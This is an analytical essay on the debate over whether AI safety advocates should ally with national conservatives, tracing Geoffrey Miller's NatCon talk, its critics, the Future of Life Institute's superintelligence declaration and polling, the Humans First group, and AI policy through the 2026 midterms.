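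Miller also drew objections for including "Rationalists" among those who look to ASI as a god. He explained that he considers himself a Rationalist in many ways, that many Rationalists had been "absolutely central" to analysing AI risk, and that the phrase "common denominator" implied overlap rather than total agreement. That reading of the phrase is strained, because he said in the next sentence of the talk that ASI, "to them", will be the new prophet, saviour and god. One reader still did not understand why he stressed this overlap instead of mentioning that many rationalists and conservatives both want to stop ASI. The reader guessed that he wanted to show loyalty to his new allies or head off suspicion of his own rationalist ties.

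Another commenter defended the passage, arguing that leaving out rationalists' hostility to religion would look like lying by omission. Sotala disagreed, saying that a speaker can mention only a few things, that most of the audience had never heard of rationalists, and that nobody would have noticed their absence. Remmelt thought the talk did the community more good than harm because it introduced conservatives to extinction risk, an idea that came from AI safety researchers, and made it easier for those researchers to speak to conservatives later.

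### Partisan language and accuracy

Sotala also noticed that Miller had introduced the talk by saying AI should not be a partisan issue, but then presented AI as something liberals were doing to conservatives. Liberals who heard this might decide that AI was on their side, or support it just because conservatives hated it. Miller replied that he was tailoring arguments to each audience and would talk to liberals about inequality.

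Sotala complained that Miller used partisan insults and made untrue claims. Miller had told the conference that the big AI companies want users to form their most intimate relationships with AIs. Sotala replied that OpenAI had recently made GPT-5 less flattering and less emotionally expressive, and that the main chatbots were at the time trained to refuse sexual role-play. After another reader mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's plans for Meta, Sotala accepted that the description more or less fitted two companies, Meta and Musk's xAI. Sotala also drafted an alternative passage for the talk, saying that chatbot relationships had become so worrying that "even liberals" were concerned, and that on this issue "they are with us".

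That version would keep the conservative appeal to marriage and lose very little. It would also still work if other political audiences heard it, which matters because those audiences are no longer separate. Within days of the talk, readers of The Verge and LessWrong had seen its most hostile lines, which a later speech to liberals about inequality would have to overcome.

Leicht had warned of a related risk in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that May. After Trump's re-election, many AI policy organisations with left-of-centre records had begun to talk about American supremacy and beating China. He thought Republican officials could see through this, and that an organisation caught doing it would lose its standing as a neutral expert and be remembered for it by Democrats. He thought the organisations would most likely fail to change Republican policy but sound right-wing enough for Democrats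 to reject them. He also noted that Republicans might well lose the 2026 midterms.

Miller is a conservative, so he can't be accused of pretending to be one. Leicht's warning applies more to readers who take Miller's advice and copy his language without sharing his politics.

### Honesty about religion and transhumanism

But Miller was not a complete insider. On the EA Forum, a reader he addressed as David asked whether Miller opposed atheism or transhumanism. David wrote that if Miller didn't, it seemed "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to talk to national conservatives as though he shared their fears.

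Miller answered that he was now agnostic rather than atheist, partly because the world might be a simulation and its programmers would be much like gods. He did not oppose reproductive technology or polygenic screening, which uses many genetic variants to estimate embryos' traits. He said modest genetic selection or modification over generations was "fine with me". He opposed the kind of transhumanism that has turned into contempt for human beings as they are and welcomes their replacement by machines. He also thought too many atheists in the AI safety community had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

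His answer on transhumanism is coherent, but he didn't give it at the conference. There he used the word as an insult, speaking to people who, like Bovard, object much more broadly to redesigning human beings. His answer on religion is weaker. In the talk he mocked atheist developers for having "a god-shaped hole in their souls" and asked the audience to treat them as "apostates to our faith", without mentioning that he didn't hold that faith.

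The question came up again after Miller spoke of having "a prayer" for AI developers in a 48-minute interview with Bannon's *War Room*. A reader he addressed as Tobias expected many viewers to take this literally and to suspect him of pretending when they learned that he practised no religion. Tobias suggested that Miller say openly that he was not a Christian and become "the outsider who gets us". Miller replied that there are no atheists in foxholes and that even an agnostic may pray when facing extinction. He also thought his years of posts on X made him "credibly an insider to the conservative right".

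Miller said elsewhere that giving liberals and conservatives different messages is compatible with "epistemic and ethical integrity". That is surely true of choosing which harms to discuss. A reasonable test is whether the speaker would be comfortable if each audience heard what he told the other. Miller passes part of this test, since he published the full talk on the EA Forum and answered questions about his beliefs there. But he would have lost little by following Tobias's advice, and it would have protected him from an obvious attack.

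Habryka's wider complaint was about Miller's conduct. He did not regard Miller as a community member in good standing, because he thought Miller often broke norms of reasonable discourse, especially on X. Miller replied that X is for "influence, persuasion, and impact" and that he writes differently there than on LessWarong. Another commenter said that Habryka was also insulting on X and that insiders received more leniency than outsiders. Few people can check the technical danger that AI safety advocates warn about, so advocates could lose the public's trust if they gain a reputation for exaggeration or abuse. To keep that trust, they would also have to hold their own leaders to the same standard as Miller.

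### The case against a popular movement

Leicht's objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published on 3 September 2025 during NatCon, applies to the left as much as the right. He argued that few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit by appealing to concerns about jobs and the environment and to dislike of technology companies. He argued that the movement would then struggle to stay focused on existential risk.

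One problem for an AI safety movement is that useful policy keeps changing, while members commit themselves to specific demands and may see a change as betrayal. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computation used in training, would later have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Another problem is that members can't tell whether they are winning, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and use the figures to decide when to move from seat belts to car design. Leicht expected members to drift towards more tangible causes, until the movement became "an everything bagel of populist commitments".

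He compared this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. AI safety, he wrote, had no goal that ambitious. But Miller did have one, and "Stop building ASI" is as simple as "leave", so the point about changing demands is weaker against him than against advocates of detailed regulation. It would become stronger again when legislators had to define ASI and decide which training runs to forbid.

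Leicht's point about authenticity is harder for Miller to answer. He argued that senators took the opposition to the moratorium seriously because they believed it was spontaneous. If AI safety groups had spent the previous year organising the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the phone calls by tracing them to their funders. Administration officials were already watching where AI safety money went. Paying for a conservative movement could therefore make existing conservative opposition less persuasive.

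Alex McCoy, who works on building a left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer in 2026 that Leicht's view was typical of the AI safety community's "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. In his view, persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so AI safety advocates have to ally with people who can bring votes. McCoy said a small group of investors and executives has enormous power and no guardrails. He called jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of this problem, which also worries people who fear extinction.

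Both men can cite a 2025 poll by the organisation Seismic, in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy can argue that extinction will never reach the agenda without a larger coalition, and Leicht that such a coalition would give up the issue first in a negotiation. McCoy explains why organised groups have power but doesn't show that they would use it to reduce existential risk. Leicht admitted to a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

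Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also reported little cohesion among the movement's possible members, who include striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and superintelligence researchers. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA Forum, is more hopeful. It calls for at least one wing of the movement to meet people in unions, churches and town halls, and to build on a shared fear of concentrated power, even among people who fear it for different reasons.

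### Between an alliance and staying out

Leicht still supported some public advocacy, but preferred that it come from groups representing a narrow constituency on a narrow issue, such as Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Religious parents campaigning against AI companions would fit this model. They would have less reason to drift, and their mistakes would not discredit safety researchers.

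Another proposal is for AI safety advocates to stay nonpartisan and form alliances one issue at a time. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that opposition to chemical and biological weapons has never become strongly partisan in the United States. The commenter was willing to work with partisan groups on specific legislation, as long as advocates kept saying that the issue transcends party and welcomed AI sceptics on the left just as warmly. Miller similarly told another reader that AI safety should not be coded as either liberal or conservative.

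*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the mission requires, from "hobby politics," which advocates should avoid. The first includes treaties and limits on computing power. The second is everything else, such as immigration or feminism, and it makes advocates less credible to people who don't already agree with them. By this standard, Miller's call for a treaty belonged in his talk, but his remarks about immigrants "out-breeding" native populations did not. Miller could answer that he used those remarks to get a conservative audience to care about the treaty, but he had other ways to do that, including talking about unemployment and parents' authority over their children's education.

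The EA Forum writer who had warned about a left-right split proposed a looser arrangement, in which people on the left and right organise separately, support each other where they can, and never pretend to hold the other side's beliefs. The writer had "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and equally little in making conservatives pretend to be leftists. This avoids the problem that David and Tobias raised, because a Christian can speak to Christians and a trade unionist to trade unionists. It also requires less trust than a formal alliance. But each side would still have to avoid treating the other as the enemy, and Miller called the people building ASI leftists and liberals in his talk, then ended it by describing them as "our political enemies".

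## Evidence from campaigns that joined left and right

In the year after Miller's talk, AI safety groups tried several versions of the alliance he wanted. The largest came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. These campaigns are an imperfect test of Miller's proposal because nearly all of them also included the left.

### One demand among thirty-three

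On 22 October 2025, seven weeks after NatCon 5, the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon signed, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names other conservative and religious signatories: the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Kim was more guarded and objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". The demand was milder than Miller's.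 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense".

The institute then tried for a fuller agreement. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives. Joe Allen, a longtime correspondent for Bannon's *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed. The Verge reported that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. The institute had chosen the guests and earlier workshops had worked on the text, which makes that figure less impressive.

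The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim signed again. So did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Institute for Family Studies signed too, as did Michael Toscano, who had asked at NatCon for a share in deciding how AI arrives and was now endorsing a prohibition.

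The declaration has 33 principles, and the one on superintelligence closely follows the October statement. It would forbid development until scientists broadly agree that humans can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. This is good evidence against the LessWrong commenter who doubted that national conservatives and AI safety advocates had a common aim. But signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so we can't tell from a signature which of the 33 a person would fight for. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has also signed, which suggests that the wording is loose enough for a company developing advanced AI to accept.

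The drafters also left out the hardest question, since none of the principles mentions China, treaties or inspections. That gap became public on 15 September 2026, when Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. This was almost exactly what the commenter had predicted, that nationalists would support limits on American companies but not an international agreement. Cutting off chips might slow China down, and Bannon could argue that this makes a treaty less urgent, but it would not give either government a reason to trust that the other had stopped.

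### What the institute's poll can support

The institute also commissioned a survey that suggests voters agree with the declaration. *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, first asking them to choose between two visions of AI. One combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy and corporate accountability. The other combined fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and testing, and reliance on markets. Respondents preferred the first vision by 80% to 10% overall, and Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%.

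The poll's stated margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference probably comes from weighting, which makes the poll about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. Chance can't explain a 70-point gap even in a sample that small, but the question design could explain some of it. Someone who cared only about chatbots and children would have had to choose the first vision, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

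A separate question on superintelligence is more useful. In response, 69% favoured the prohibition, 9% opposed it and 22% took neither side. But the wording included attractive conditions (scientific consensus and public support) and mentioned no drawbacks, such as the chance that China would go ahead. The institute had organised the drafting of the declaration, ran the poll itself, and was spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already overstated the result of an earlier poll. He said in the October press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", although 64% in that poll wanted development to wait for proof of safety. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo.

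The poll supports, at most, the claim that most Trump voters don't object to a conditional ban when someone describes it to them. It can't show that they would base their vote on it, and existential risk had come last among the public's worries in Seismic's 2025 poll.

### Stigma in the joint campaigns

The joint texts called for legal liability, and for criminal penalties against executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. These demands are much closer to Habryka's position than to Miller's call to ostracise developers, which the texts did not take up, and they allowed AI researchers and even Suleyman to sign. Bannon's attacks on "the oligarchs" were harsher, but he too aimed them at people with power over the industry rather than at everyone who works on AI.

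In April 2026 an attacker targeted Sam Altman's house. There is no known connection between the attack and conservative outreach.

### Holding a position against Trump

dr_s had predicted that many populist allies would leave if Trump decided AI was good. He already had by the time of NatCon, and he then went further, trying to block state AI laws by executive order although the Senate had rejected a moratorium.

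Bannon held to his position, warning in December 2025 that a fast, lightly regulated expansion of AI was a trap that would unite left and right against the president, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. By June, *War Room* was running repeated episodes against the AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. Bannon then shared a stage with Sanders. In Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), Toscano accused "Silicon Valley and the federal government" of a transhumanist project to supplant the human person.

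Other conservatives held their position on AI while avoiding a fight with Trump. Raw Story reported in *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* that Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who now chairs Humans First, said "it's really not about President Trump" and blamed lawmakers. Blaming lawmakers instead of Trump keeps her welcome among his supporters, but it is awkward because, according to Fortune, the White House had rebuffed Republican lawmakers each time they tried to constrain the industry.

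Ordinary voters are a better test of dr_s's prediction than Bannon, who has his own audience and can safely disagree with Trump. A 2025 Pew survey found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Together with the institute's 73%, this suggests that most Trump voters had not simply adopted Trump's enthusiasm for AI. It doesn't show what they would do if he asked them to choose.

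On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord was a different sort of test because Trump could now say he had dealt with the problem. He called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Bolt's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, presented it as a safety achievement, while Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported progressive attacks on the non-binding pledge.

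The declaration's signatories had already rejected this approach when they asked for oversight with real authority to prohibit and override, "not industry self-regulation". Anyone who signed in March and then accepted the accord as sufficient would be abandoning that principle. But critics can more easily justify ending their campaign when a president claims to have secured safety than when he opposes it. It is unclear how Bannon, Humans First or the evangelical leaders responded to the accord, so their earlier record is only partly reassuring.

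dr_s had expected churches to be steadier partners than Trump's movement. Moore and Kim have been consistent, signing both texts, more than four months apart, and giving moral reasons that don't depend on who is president. But Bannon and Beck signed both as well, and Bannon did more in public, at some risk to his standing with Trump. Church institutions have also committed themselves less than the list of names suggests. The Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the declaration as an organisation, but Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, appears among the individual endorsers. Benanti advises the pope, and his signature on the October statement did not commit the Vatican. So far, the churches' advantage in reliability is plausible but unproven.

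### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Allen began thinking in 2025 about a movement that would combine *War Room* listeners with disaffected liberals. He never shared the "doomers'" expectation of collective ruin, but he found their warnings, even if exaggerated, compelling enough to build a movement on. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a research and policy nonprofit, and that talks about a new group began that summer. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. The center incubated the group and lent it money. Kremer led the conservative coalition, and Alex McCoy led the progressive one.

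The group opened in March with a tour of town halls, including four in Florida in the first week. More than fifty people came to one in a Manhattan church, where Spitfire News reported that the audience was mostly liberal and that Allen sat in a back corner. Organisers warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, so the group was not hiding the extinction argument behind more popular causes. The evening also showed a conflict inside the coalition. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them, but Humans First was supporting a Florida bill that would probably require companies to verify users' ages, perhaps by collecting identity documents. The bill, proposed by Governor Ron DeSantis, passed the state senate, but the Republican speaker of the house refused to hold a vote.

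A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that left and right have different vocabularies and ways of working. Allen left over the split. The progressives began forming a separate group, and McCoy, who had helped set it up, later left as well.

Some conservatives had by then decided that the whole project was fake. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, The Dossier, a newsletter published by Jordan Schachtel, called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had built and disguised. The charge combines documented facts with guesses about motive:

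- **Founders.** Staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group. People from the center also asked Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser, who could lead its conservative half, and he recommended Kremer.
- **Money.** Coefficient Giving, the effective altruist funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Humans First has not repaid the center's loan, and Kremer won't disclose the amount.
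- **Purpose.** The Dossier offers no document or witness to show that the founders wanted to censor speech. It infers this from the politics of effective altruism and from the elasticity of the word "safety".

Both main accounts come from interested parties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which Transformer places on the accelerationist side of the dispute.

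Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that Humans First was already independent when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". Even if all of that is true, the loan came from an organisation he had helped to fund, so it is reasonable to point out an indirect link. That link doesn't show that her views are insincere. She had spent more than a decade in conservative politics and had helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Even The Dossier conceded that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism might be genuine, and wrote that the coalition's architects "harvested" such views rather than creating them.

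Critics traced a popular campaign to its funders and used that to dismiss it, roughly as Leicht had warned. The damage was limited. Transformer found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but judged that it had played a significant part in the conservative rebrand. The rebrand didn't satisfy the critics. The Daily Wire ran Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, which attacked the group for using a left-wing network to organise protests. Some of this would have happened whatever the group did, since David Sacks was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI in November 2025, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. But the founders made the attack easier by not appearing on the website, because The Dossier could then present their absence as a discovery. By contrast, an organiser told Spitfire News about the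 center's role when asked.

Kremer's history also caused problems on the left. Before a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, some progressives emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, worried about Humans First's conservative ties. She went ahead, and more than 30 people of varied politics turned up in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Most knew little about the group beyond its name. A single-issue alliance worked there because people could oppose the building without endorsing Kremer. It is less clear that the protest had much to do with superintelligence.

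### Preemption and the campaign against Trahan

Critics of a popular movement feared that broader causes would crowd out existential risk. The best evidence for this comes from a fight over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI laws. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a bargain in which Congress would adopt an enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

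Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. By Leicht's account, the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

Leicht attributes this partly to the alliance that safety groups had joined to defeat the 2025 moratorium. It included child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists, most of whom "would never go for a deal" that traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Somebody worried mainly about extinction might accept that trade, but it offers little to a parent who wants a state law on chatbots. The alliance was therefore very good at blocking bills but poorly suited to negotiating one.

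He admits that he liked the draft, that it was probably never going to pass, and that the safety groups were reasonable to wait for a better offer. So the episode doesn't prove that other concerns took priority over existential risk, since advocates who cared only about that risk might also have opposed the draft if they expected stronger terms later. The advertisements are stronger evidence, because they didn't mention safety and so the campaign did nothing to teach voters why frontier rules matter.

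The prohibition on superintelligence, however, survived a negotiation with unions, churches and family groups, who could have insisted on talking only about jobs and children. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as siding with the "doomers". A broad coalition can apparently get the issue as far as a bill, but both sponsors are on the left, and Humans First had meanwhile shifted its focus towards data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears.

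### After the midterms

Miller's case to AI safety readers began with the fact that Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, had reported that AI executives were preparing for a Democratic Congress even as the White House welcomed them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

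The result weakens Miller's premise but does not refute it. Democrats can now choose which bills reach a vote, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Republican support was once necessary at every stage and is now necessary only at the end, which favours focusing on persuadable senators and Trump himself over appealing to the right in general. Trump also controls the agencies that would enforce any law. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes JD Vance.

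The election also supports part of Leicht's warning about groups that tried to sound right-wing. Humans First gave up its bipartisan identity seven months before Democrats won Congress. It can still speak to Republicans whose votes a bill would need, but it will probably have less access to the people who decide what it contains. The safety groups that rejected the Trahan draft now look wiser, because they can hope for better terms from a friendlier Congress.

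Republican support matters most for the treaty in Miller's plan, which is the part the alliance has done least to advance. The president must negotiate a formal treaty and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, so Democrats can't produce one alone. Around the time he announced the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi, as The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bannon's position on working with China is much closer to Trump's than to Sanders's.
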